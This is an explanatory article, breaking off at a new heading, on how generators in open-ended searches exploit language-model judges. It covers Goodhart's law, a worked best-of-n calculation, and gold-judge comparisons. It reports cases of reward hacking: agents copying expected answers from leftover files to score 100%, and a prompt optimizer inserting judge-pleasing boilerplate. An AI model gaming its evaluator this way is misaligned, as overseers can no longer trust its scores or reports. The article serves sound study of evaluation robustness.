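# How Generators Exploit Language-Model Judges of Interestingness

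## Why some searches ask a language model what is interesting

Open-ended search is the attempt to build computer programs that keep producing new and worthwhile things, such as training tasks for a robot, programs, research ideas, pictures or stories, without a fixed goal at which to stop. Researchers usually model it on biological evolution and human technology, since neither works toward a final design. Most such searches have no exact test of whether a product is good, and since 2023 a growing number have used a language model to decide. One model or procedure, the generator, proposes candidates. Another, the judge, rates how interesting each one is, and the search keeps and builds on those with high ratings. However, a search that selects hard enough for high ratings can find outputs that score well without being newer or better.

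Ordinary optimization relies on an objective function, which measures how close a candidate is to the goal. An open-ended search has no goal, and even when a goal exists, closeness to it can mislead. For example, a simulated two-legged walker falls over on every early attempt, so a better leg swing doesn't raise its score for distance walked. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed novelty search, which drops the goal and rewards behavior unlike anything the search has found before. On their maze and walking tasks, novelty search significantly outperformed searching for the objective.

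A search that rewards difference still needs a way to decide which differences count. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output number T after studying the first t outputs, and E for the expected value. The system is novel if an observer who stops learning at any point t always has harder outputs ahead: for every T > t there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if more study always reduces the expected error: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. A television showing pure static is not novel, because once the observer knows the distribution of the noise, nothing further is surprising. A television that jumps at random between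 unrelated channels is not learnable, because studying old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

This definition still includes interestingness, which Hughes and colleagues place in the choice of ℓ, because ℓ reflects which features the observer cares to predict. For AI research, they treat humans as the most important observers. Some researchers still look for a formula. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) ties interestingness to how much more compactly a system will later be able to describe its data. The alternatives are to have people judge every candidate, which is impractical when a run produces thousands, or to have a language model judge in their place.

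### One turn of the cycle

These searches keep an archive, a store of accepted candidates from which later ones descend. Take a search for short stories. One turn goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent story from the archive, often at random.
2. The generator receives the parent in its prompt and writes a variant.
3. The judge receives the variant, in some designs together with similar stories from the archive, and returns a score or a yes or no.
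4. The program adds the variant to the archive if the verdict is good enough, and otherwise throws it away.

An accepted variant can become a parent, so wrongly accepting one can affect more than one story, while a rejection sets the search back very little. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI research agent looked for training methods against sycophancy and power seeking in language models. In one version of the experiment, it could train only on proposals that a Claude Sonnet 5 judge with web search rated above 60 for surprise. A rejected proposal used up one iteration, and the agent could resubmit without limit. A judge rated the winning methods far more novel than those from runs without the filter, but the higher ratings alone don't show whether the ideas were newer or were worded to pass the filter.

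The pattern has spread widely. *QD-Rec* (2026), a search for varied recommendations, lists eight earlier systems that put a large model inside a loop of this kind, for products from creative text to algorithms and agent designs. Unlike a story, an algorithm can be run and scored. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using a critic model's "interestingness signal" to steer automated psychology experiments.

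### Three designs

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model to choose what a learning agent should practise next. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward when it succeeds. OMNI first estimates whether a task is learnable. It keeps a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate on each task, reweights both to favor hard tasks, and uses the gap between them to measure learning progress. The gap is near zero both for tasks the agent has mastered and for tasks far beyond it. Endless trivial tasks still pass this test, such as laying out silverware in slightly new arrangements.

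The program uses the language model to identify trivial tasks. It labels the task with the highest success rate interesting and asks the model which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison. It then does the same with the unlabeled task that has the next-highest success rate, and continues until every task has a label. Boring tasks keep a thousandth of their sampling weight.

Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 tasks that they counted as interesting. They added 90 numerical repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks set up so that the agent always failed. With GPT-3 as judge, the agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, against 9 with learning progress alone and 3 with random sampling. Replacing GPT-3 with an "oracle" that stood in for a perfect judge hardly improved the result. This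 is good evidence that the model can recognize a dull task. But the researchers had written the whole task list in advance, so no generator was producing tasks to suit the judge.

In a second experiment, in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks, three at a time, and wrote the conditions for checking success. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 and 0 in the comparison runs. Those runs used random tasks, most of which were too hard, so the gap may be due as much to GPT-4's estimate of difficulty as to its judgment of what is interesting.

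*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) widened the space of tasks to anything the generator can write as code for a physics simulator. A language model receives examples of similar tasks that earlier agents learned or failed to learn, and describes a new one. A second prompt turns the description into a Python program containing the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. GPT-4o then judges whether the new task is interesting compared with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If it is, an agent trains on the task for about an hour. Tasks that the agent learns enter the archive as successes. If the agent fails a task, the system revises it, and archives it as a failure if it stays unlearned.

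The judge's prompt sets a low bar, since a task needs to meet only one of its criteria to count as interesting: being novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful to people. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one. It may have rejected so few because the generator, which was also prompted to propose interesting tasks, produced few uninteresting ones, or because the filter was lenient. A comparison run without the request for interesting tasks or the judge's filter produced less varied tasks, as measured by embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). That measure does not depend on the judge, but because the comparison removed both parts at once, it cannot show what the filter contributed.

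Faldor and colleagues also proposed a measure of progress, which counts suitably difficult tasks that the agent solves and a language model finds interesting. In their runs, every task the agents learned met the interestingness condition. The measure uses the same notion of interest as the search, so it is a weak check on the search.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) still uses this design. Its tasks are tests for language models, and a judge decides whether each new task is "interestingly new" compared with its three nearest neighbors in the archive. The program finds those neighbors by embedding the task's name, description, claimed capability, estimated difficulty and a sample instruction. The generator's wording therefore affects which old tasks the judge sees.

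Quality-diversity search, the third approach, looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. The best-known archive for storing these solutions is a grid. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which divides a space of features, such as a robot's height and weight, into cells and keeps the best solution found for each cell. A new solution is added if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there.

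*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, or QDAIF (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), applied the grid to writing, where no instrument measures either the features or the quality. Its generator, a model with 13 billion parameters, receives three example texts and continues with a fourth. The judge is a larger model that the researchers had trained to follow instructions. Its scores come from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next word before producing one, rather than from a written rating. To score quality, the program prompts the judge with the text and a yes-or-no question, then compares the logarithms of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to get a score from 0 to 1. If the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, a judge that assigns "yes" nine times the probability of "no" gives a score of 0.9.

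The same method, with opposed labels, determines a text's position on the grid. The prompt asks whether an opinion is "positive" or "negative", or whether a story is "horror" or "romance", and the relative probabilities of the two labels place the text along an axis. Bradley and colleagues divided the axis into 20 cells of unequal width, with fourteen of them in the first and last 5% of the axis, because the model's probabilities did not change evenly with the sentiment of the text. This worked better than equal cells for opinion pieces, but equal cells got the higher total score for horror and romance. The layout of the grid therefore depends on how the judge assigns probabilities as well as on the writing.

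The question used to score quality was sometimes narrow. For opinions about eating vegetables, it covered only whether the text was on topic, though for stories it covered flow, plot and repetition. A standard run produced 2,000 candidates for 20 cells, about a hundred per cell if they spread evenly, and each cell kept the candidate with the highest score. A later version for poetry dropped the probabilities and had GPT-4 rate each poem from 1 to 10 and choose its genre and tone from lists of five.

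The judge's input differs from design to design, and with it the openings for a misleading score.

| Design | What the judge receives | What the verdict decides |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI, in games with a fixed task list | Names of tasks, and of those the agent does well | How often the agent practises a task |
| OMNI-EPIC | The new task's description and code, beside ten similar tasks | Whether an agent trains on the task at all |
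| QDAIF | The finished text | Whether the text enters the grid, and in which cell |

A judge that sees only task names cannot check them against the tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and OMNI still beat the alternatives, though people had chosen those names too. In OMNI-EPIC, the judge can check a task's description against its code, provided it works out what the code does. One generated task has the robot demolish a tower until no block rests on another, but the success test only requires the highest block to be within one block's height of the lowest, so a pile two blocks high can pass. The judge receives no recording of the task in action. In QDAIF, the judge reads the text itself, so there is no separate description to mislead it. Phrasing can still happen to raise the probability of "yes", and Bradley and colleagues suspected this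 of some of their top-rated texts.

### The argument for a model's judgment

Zhang and colleagues begin their case for OMNI by arguing that formulas fail to capture what is interesting. Researchers have written many measures of novelty, diversity and curiosity, but searches that optimize them tend to score well without achieving what the measure was meant to encourage, an instance of Goodhart's law. An agent rewarded for being different, for example, can produce any number of trivial solutions that differ only on the surface.

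They next assume that language models have already absorbed human notions of interestingness. People constantly write about what excites or bores them, and the models have trained on that writing. They argue that a model's judgment will therefore guide a search better than a hand-written measure.

The evidence for this second premise is mixed. The Crafter results support it, at least for simple tasks. Hughes and colleagues repeat it, but cite OMNI for it. A harder test used Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by selecting the ones they liked. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human selectors with vision-language models, for 2,000 sessions per run. The archive made by people scored better on most measures, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that exploring agents that rely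 on a model's judgment of interestingness do so without checking it against what people select.

Even if models and people agree closely about ordinary tasks and stories, the conclusion follows only if the model's judgment stays reliable on outputs that a search has selected because the model rated them highly. The argument leaves this premise unstated. The complaint against formulas concerned this kind of selection, since a novelty measure may rank a random sample sensibly and go wrong only when a search finds the exceptions. A model that agrees with people on ordinary cases could still have the same flaw.

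A language model might do better than a formula because it can weigh many considerations at once, so a single trick should help a candidate less. Faldor et al. and Bradley et al. also appeal to the finding that models are often better at evaluating an answer than at producing one. But that finding is about typical answers, and a search that keeps only the top-rated candidate in each cell does not select typical ones.

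Zhang and colleagues do not rely on the missing premise. In their discussion, they expect that "any model will have pathologies uncovered once it is a target metric", and they give the example of a generator trained to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting. They propose continually correcting the judge with new human ratings, which neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC does.

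## What counts as exploiting the judge

A search exploits its judge when optimization raises the judge's score without raising the true worth of the outputs. True worth is how well the outputs meet the designers' goal, such as ideas that are really new or stories that are really good. Optimization pressure is how hard the search selects for the judge's score, and it grows with more candidates, rounds or training steps. J(k) is the average score of the outputs that the search keeps at pressure k, and T(k) is their average true worth. The search exploits the judge between a lower pressure a and a higher pressure b if J(b) > J(a) while T(b) ≤ T(a), provided that the score rises because the judge receives the outputs as intended and rates them too highly.

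The definition describes an outcome, so the generator's intent doesn't matter. The outputs don't have to be bad, either. A search can exploit the judge during its last hundred rounds and still end with better stories than it started with.

The definition excludes a milder case, in which true worth rises but seems to rise less than the score. That comparison is hard to make precise because the judge's points and true worth have no common unit. Any imperfect judge also overrates the winners of a large contest to some extent, even when picking those winners is right.

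### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants, which often occur together. A search for interesting research ideas can suffer from all four.

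Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the judge's scores. If each score is true worth plus some error, the top-rated idea in a large batch probably ranks first partly because its error was lucky. It is still likely to be good, but not as good as its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can be used to work out how far to discount a high score. A forum reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects to the name. Its author associates Goodhart's law with things going unexpectedly wrong, whereas this error is simply a result of using an imperfect measure.

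In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outputs into a region where the usual link between score and worth no longer holds. Suppose proposals combining two fields tend to be more original than those from one field, and the judge has learned this pattern. A search that selects hard for the score may arrive at proposals that combine nine fields and make no sense. The judge's rule may have been a simplification that was accurate only for ordinary proposals, or originality may work differently at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than noise because the behavior changes sharply.

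Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes a sign of worth instead of what produces the worth. Interesting proposals may often contain a surprising pilot result because their authors tried something unusual. If the designers notice this and tell the generator to put a surprising result in every proposal, the result stops being a sign of unusual work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not help them learn.

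Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. A generator that earns a reward for every accepted proposal may learn which claims impress the judge and add them to its proposals. When the designers created the incentive themselves, as here, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them for the reward. The agent can use any of the other three mechanisms, for example by submitting fifty variants of one idea so that a random error by the judge is likely to favor one of them.

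### Selection is enough

Only the adversarial variant requires an agent with a goal. The causal variant requires someone to intervene, as the designers do when they tell the generator to include surprising results. The regressional and extremal variants occur when the generator's outputs vary, the judge overrates a few of them, and the search keeps what scores well, even if the generator has no information about the judge.

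Exploiting the judge also doesn't require changing the generator's weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. The paper compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. As n grows, so does the chance of picking an answer whose score is far too high.

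Khalaf and colleagues define hacking as requiring a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. They describe this rise and fall in true reward as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but they also note that true reward can improve steadily, decline steadily, or decline and then recover. The risk of exploitation therefore depends on the judge and the outputs, and a particular search may never reach the threshold.

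Searches that keep an archive repeat this selection many times. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, points out that choosing parents in an evolutionary loop favors the rare candidates that the evaluator overrates. The risk depends on the total number of candidates evaluated in the run, so spreading the same number of evaluations over more generations does not necessarily reduce it.

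An archive also lets new outputs inherit features from earlier ones, which best-of-n sampling does not. If a story enters the archive because of a phrase that raised the judge's score, later variants of that story are likely to contain the phrase too. Something similar can happen without an archive when a model repeatedly revises one essay in response to a model's grades.

### A worked example

A small calculation can separate the effect of noise from that of a feature the judge overrates. Each candidate has a true worth T, and the judge gives it a score S = T + E, where E is the judge's error. T and E are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search keeps the top scorer of n candidates.

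Start with noise alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general rule for normal distributions. With both means at zero, it reduces to

E[T | S = s] = s × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)),

where E[…] stands for an expected value and Var for variance. The variances here are equal, so a candidate's expected worth is half its score. The highest of n standard normal draws averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so multiplying these figures by 1.414 gives the winner's expected score, and halving the result gives its expected worth: 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29. The judge overrates the winner by as much as the winner is worth. Even so, more selection always helps.

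Now suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of containing a trick, such as a flattering phrase. A candidate with the trick has a true worth of −1, and the judge adds 6 for the trick, so its score is −1 + E + 6 = 5 + E.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected worth | Expected worth with noise alone | Chance that the winner has the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0 | 1% |
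| 10 | 2.45 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 100 | 4.67 | 0.16 | 1.77 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 6.51 | −0.96 | 2.29 | 99% |

With ten candidates, the chance that none has the trick is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, and the winner is then worth 1.09 on average. A candidate with the trick wins in nearly all the other cases, or 9.4% of the time. The expected worth is therefore about 0.904 × 1.09 − 0.094 = 0.89.

With a hundred candidates, the chance that none has the trick falls to 36.6%, which contributes 0.366 × 1.77 = 0.65. A candidate with the trick wins 58.9% of the time and contributes −0.59. In the remaining 4.5% of cases, an ordinary candidate beats at least one candidate with the trick. Doing so takes a very high score, and the winner's worth averages 2.1, which adds 0.10. The total is 0.16.

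A batch of a thousand contains about ten candidates with the trick. A candidate with the trick wins 98.9% of the time, and the ordinary winners add only 0.03, so the total is −0.96.

A random candidate scores below s with probability F(s) = 0.99 Φ(s/√2) + 0.01 Φ(s − 5), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The chance that the trick wins among n candidates is n × 0.01 × ∫ φ(s − 5) F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ ds, where φ is the standard normal density and the integral is evaluated numerically.

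Expected worth peaks at about 0.92 with around 16 candidates. As the number of candidates increases from there to a thousand, the score keeps rising while worth falls, which is judge exploitation as defined above. Noise cannot cause this fall, because worth rises throughout when noise acts alone. At n = 100, the trick lowers expected worth by about 1.6 units.

A second rating can often show whether a candidate won by luck or by a trick. With noise alone, the winner of a hundred candidates scores 3.55 on average. If the judge rates it again with a fresh error, its average score falls to 1.77, because the first error was luckier than average. A winner with the trick still averages 5. This works only if the second error is fresh, since a judge that returns the same rating every time would repeat its lucky errors.

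Checking the judge against people on ordinary outputs reveals much less. Across all candidates, the trick lowers the correlation between score and worth only from 0.71 to 0.63, which a test on a hundred random candidates could easily miss. This leaves a gap in the argument for using a model's judgment, because the judge can agree with people almost as well as before and still lead a large search to its worst candidates.

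Noise was harmless here because normal distributions rarely produce huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that selecting for ever higher scores raises expected worth without bound if worth has no upper limit, the error is independent of worth, and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential.

Errors with heavier tails can do harm even when they are independent of worth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider worth distributed evenly between 0 and 1, with an exponentially distributed error added to it. Beyond a certain point, more selection stops raising worth but does not lower it, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the distribution of worth, score and worth are negatively correlated among the top scorers, which is a strong Goodhart's law.

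For heavy tails, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a fraction of candidates smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and worth. At a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% could be counterproductive, and keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A grid that keeps one candidate in a hundred per cell is about that selective.

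### Problems that are not exploitation

A judge can be biased without being exploitable. If it adds one point to every candidate's score, their order stays the same. A uniform bias does matter when the search accepts everything above a fixed score, because more weak candidates pass. But they pass from the first round on, so optimization isn't the cause.

A bias toward one kind of output is more dangerous, because a search can produce more of that kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on months of automated prompt optimization, describes a judge that rated a backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1, because it never released memory and would crash under sustained load. A search that learns to produce well-named programs that crash is exploiting the judge, whereas a single wrong rating is just a mistake.

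An archive can also grow repetitive because the generator stops producing new ideas or the program keeps picking similar parents. This counts as exploiting the judge only if the judge rates the repeats as more and more interesting, rather than lowering its scores as their worth falls. To distinguish these cases, the gold judge needs to see earlier outputs too, since a story that reads well alone may closely resemble many earlier ones.

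Attacks on the scoring software are a separate problem, because they bypass the judge's reading. In some of Wahi's early runs, the agents under test could open files, and results from previous evaluations were still in their workspace. Agents found the expected answer to the current case in those files and copied it. On a set of 47 contract cases, they scored 100%. With the files and tools removed, the same skill scored 68.1%. On five other sets, agents scored 100% with access to the files and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it.

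The answer key for one contract case wrongly required the agents to report a single period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so a perfect score meant that the agents had seen the key. The judge had compared the answers with the key correctly, so a better judge would not have helped. The remedy was to block access to the files.

The report also describes a case of judge exploitation in the strict sense. The optimizer, a model that rewrites an agent's prompt to raise its score, made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. No agent opened a forbidden file, and according to Wahi, nothing in the edit history had indicated to the optimizer that the judge rewarded keywords. These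 results come from single runs on small test sets with one family of models, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

Software faults can also raise a score without any attack. In one of Wahi's prototypes, a second model rewrote the judge's prompt to bring the judge's ratings closer to reference ratings, most of which came from a model calibrated on human scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the program silently filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. These 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's previous scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the placeholder prompt as the best.

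### Comparing two judges over time

To detect exploitation, researchers save outputs at regular points in the run and have both the judge inside the loop and a gold judge score them. The gold judge is a person or stronger model outside the loop whose ratings estimate the target. If the inside judge's score keeps rising after the gold judge's score starts to fall, the search has probably exploited the inside judge. The gold judge has to stay outside the loop because a search that selects for its score could exploit it too.

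Gao and colleagues made this comparison systematically for reward models in 2022. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a generator against a small model and tracked the large model's score, called the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning.

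They measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of its outputs before and after optimization. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The α term describes the early gains and the β term the later losses, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

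Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they resisted optimization better. More training data also helped. A larger generator did not exploit the reward model any more than a small one, though the experiment compared only two sizes. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for a similar effect on the scores, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing optimization pressure between methods.

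Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because worth would still rise with the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the outputs move away from the answers the reward model was trained on. They considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones. Their gold judge was also a model, so the curves don't measure any difference between its ratings and what people want.

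*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends this work by relating the result to the amount of preference data as well as the KL divergence. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments.

When an imperfect reward is optimized, the true reward often rises and then falls, but not always. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, and found this pattern in 19.3% of the experiments. They drew the rewards at random, so the figure doesn't estimate how often searches exploit language-model judges.

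*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to a language model that grades answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). Their gold judge costs twenty times as much as the training judge, so they use it only once every 20 training steps. They too saw the gold score fall while the training judge's score rose.

Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias cannot produce this pattern. Suppose the judge reports T(k) + b and the gold judge T(k) + c, with b and c fixed. The curves then stay b − c apart and rise and fall together. In the worked example, a gold judge that marks everything down by 2 would rate the winner −1.11 at n = 10 and −1.84 at n = 100. Both ratings are too low, but the decline between them is real. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the directions of the curves and do not interpret the size of the gap.

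The argument fails if c changes during the run, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison alone cannot rule this out. A search might produce increasingly ornate stories, and a gold judge biased against ornament would rate them lower even if they were no worse. So they also examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly marked as satisfied and how the answers had changed. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that their quality had really declined.

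The gold judge may also share the judge's weakness. Suppose in the worked example it measures worth perfectly, except that it gives the trick a bonus of 3, half of what the judge gives. Its average rating of the winner would then rise from 1.2 at n = 10 to 1.9 at n = 100 and 2.0 at n = 1,000, while true worth falls from 0.89 to −0.96. Both judges' ratings would rise, so comparing them would not reveal the exploitation. A gold judge from a different model family is less likely to share such a weakness, but models trained on similar text may still overrate the same tricks. Human ratings of a few outputs from the beginning and end of the run provide a further check.

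In open-ended search, many judges rate a candidate against its neighbors in the archive. These neighbors change as the archive grows, so the same story can receive a different score in round 10 than in round 500. For the two curves to be comparable over time, both judges need to rescore all the saved outputs with the same instructions and the same comparison stories.

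## What happened when searches were run against a model's judgment

The clearest early case used images, so anyone can check the judge's verdicts by looking. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to score highly with a classifier, a neural network that names the object in a photograph. Their main classifier, AlexNet, had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs. Although AlexNet is not a language model and did not judge interestingness, the search was an early version of the grid method MAP-Elites, with one cell for each category and the classifier's confidence in that category as the score.

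The researchers hoped for recognizable pictures, since people had bred them on Picbreeder using the same encoding, in which a small network computes each pixel's color from its position. After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence was 88.1%, similar to that for natural photographs, and many images scored above 99.99%. Yet people could not tell what many of these images were supposed to show. A second encoding, which set every pixel separately, produced images resembling television static. Its median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, but for 45 categories it still produced static that the classifier labeled with at least 99% confidence.

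Many of the images contained a fragment of the right object. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, not the probability of the image itself, so it needs only the features that separate one category from the others. An image can therefore be unlike any photograph and still get a near-certain label, which is the extremal Goodhart described above. Repeating a feature often helped a little. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence tended to fall slightly.

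Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether other classifiers would catch the fakes. A second network with the same design and training data, but a different random start, gave the same label to 64% of the images. Both networks were more than 99% confident in only 6% of them. Checking the images with a separate judge, even one this similar, would therefore have raised doubts about most of them. Adding more judges to the search itself helped less. When the search had to raise the average confidence of three different networks, it still reached 90% in 231 of the 1,000 categories within 4,000 generations.

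Retraining had mixed results. The researchers added the fooling images to the training data as a separate category, and the median confidence a new search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the new category. It had learned to detect the encoding's style rather than whether a picture showed anything. With a classifier for handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

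### The same method in an art exhibition

In 2015 the same three researchers proposed the Innovation Engine, which was meant to produce an endless stream of interesting things. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, describes its first version, which again used a trained classifier, MAP-Elites, the 1,000 categories and the Picbreeder encoding, with the classifier's confidence as the score. This time the three researchers stressed how many of the images resembled creative depictions of real objects. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), they entered a selection in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury accepted the work, and it won an award.

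The score cannot explain the contrast, because the classifier gave high confidence to good and bad images alike. One difference is that people chose which images to exhibit. The standards also differed, since the fooling experiment tested whether a person would name the object unprompted, while exhibited pictures only have to be worth looking at. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many of their images made sense once a viewer knew the label, so a title alone can make a failed starfish look like a stylized one.

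A judge that is unreliable on single outputs can still help fill a collection with varied material for people to choose from, but an unattended search has nobody to make that choice. The award also doesn't show how many of the images were good. Lehman and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They evolved three-dimensional objects and found in a user study that the classifier's confidence was linked to how recognizable the objects were. Their program multiplied the confidence scores from six camera angles, so a pattern that the classifier recognized from only one side scored poorly.

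### People rate QDAIF's winners

The human study in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* is the most detailed comparison of a language-model judge with people in an evolutionary search. It covered 28 experiments, including QDAIF, simpler methods and variants. The researchers took five texts from each experiment, spread from one end of the grid to the other. Six annotators, who were co-authors and colleagues, rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each of the 140 texts. They rated quality from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and relevance to the topic, and assigned each text to one of three categories (for example, romance, horror or neither).

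People generally gave higher ratings to texts that the judge scored higher. But among texts scored between 0.995 and 1, scores and ratings were no longer correlated. This band covers only half a percent of the scale, but it held about as many texts as much wider bands below it, because the researchers had chosen the bands to contain similar numbers of texts. Selection pushes texts into this band. If the score is the rescaled probability of "yes", then 0.995 means that "yes" is 199 times as probable as "no", and 0.999 means 999 times. The search treats this difference as a difference in quality, although both scores amount to near-certainty.

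Bradley and colleagues suspected from this result that some phrasings inflated the score, but the narrow range of scores could also explain it. Scores that close together would correlate weakly with human ratings even if the judge had no exploitable flaw, especially since the two annotators differed by 0.9 points on average. A drop in human ratings near the top would be stronger evidence of exploitation than a plateau, but the researchers say only that people may have preferred texts with slightly lower scores. The study also compared final winners with one another rather than early texts with late ones, so it cannot show whether quality fell during a run.

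The judge did better at placing texts in categories. It agreed with an individual annotator 73% of the time, as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. Agreement rose to 82% on texts where both annotators chose the same label, and to 95% where that label was not neutral. The judge can therefore tell a horror story from a romance about as well as a person can. But the increase comes from leaving out ambiguous texts, and a search also fills the ambiguous cells in the middle of the grid.

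Comparing the five methods below gives a rough idea of what the search added. They differ in which texts serve as examples in the generator's prompt. Each method produced the same number of texts, and the judge's scores determined which of them represented the method in the human study. The human quality-diversity score combines people's ratings with the number of categories they found in the set. It averaged 0.606 over the whole study.

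| Method | Examples in the generator's prompt | Human rating, 1–5 | Human quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Three written by hand | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Shuffled prompt | The same three in varying order | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Random search | Any earlier text | 3.30 | 0.606 |
| Quality-only search | From the 100 texts that the judge scored highest | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| QDAIF | From the best-scored texts in the grid's cells | 3.90 | 0.772 |

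QDAIF significantly outperformed every alternative on the judge's own scores. Human raters put it roughly level with a fixed prompt that involved no evolution, and rated its texts slightly worse on average, so some of its advantage with the judge did not carry over to people. The quality-only search, which selected only for the judge's score, did worse still. But each average rating comes from 15 texts, five for each of three tasks, and just shuffling the order of the examples lowered the average by 0.63, so differences of that size can't confidently be attributed to exploitation.

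The judge and human raters also disagreed about the effect of generator size. On stories that ranged from romance to horror, human ratings rose from 3.43 for a generator with 13 billion parameters to 4.03 for one with 70 billion. The judge's total score for the grid was lowest for the largest of the three generators, so a designer who relied on it would have picked a model whose stories people liked less.

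### Searches that copied the question

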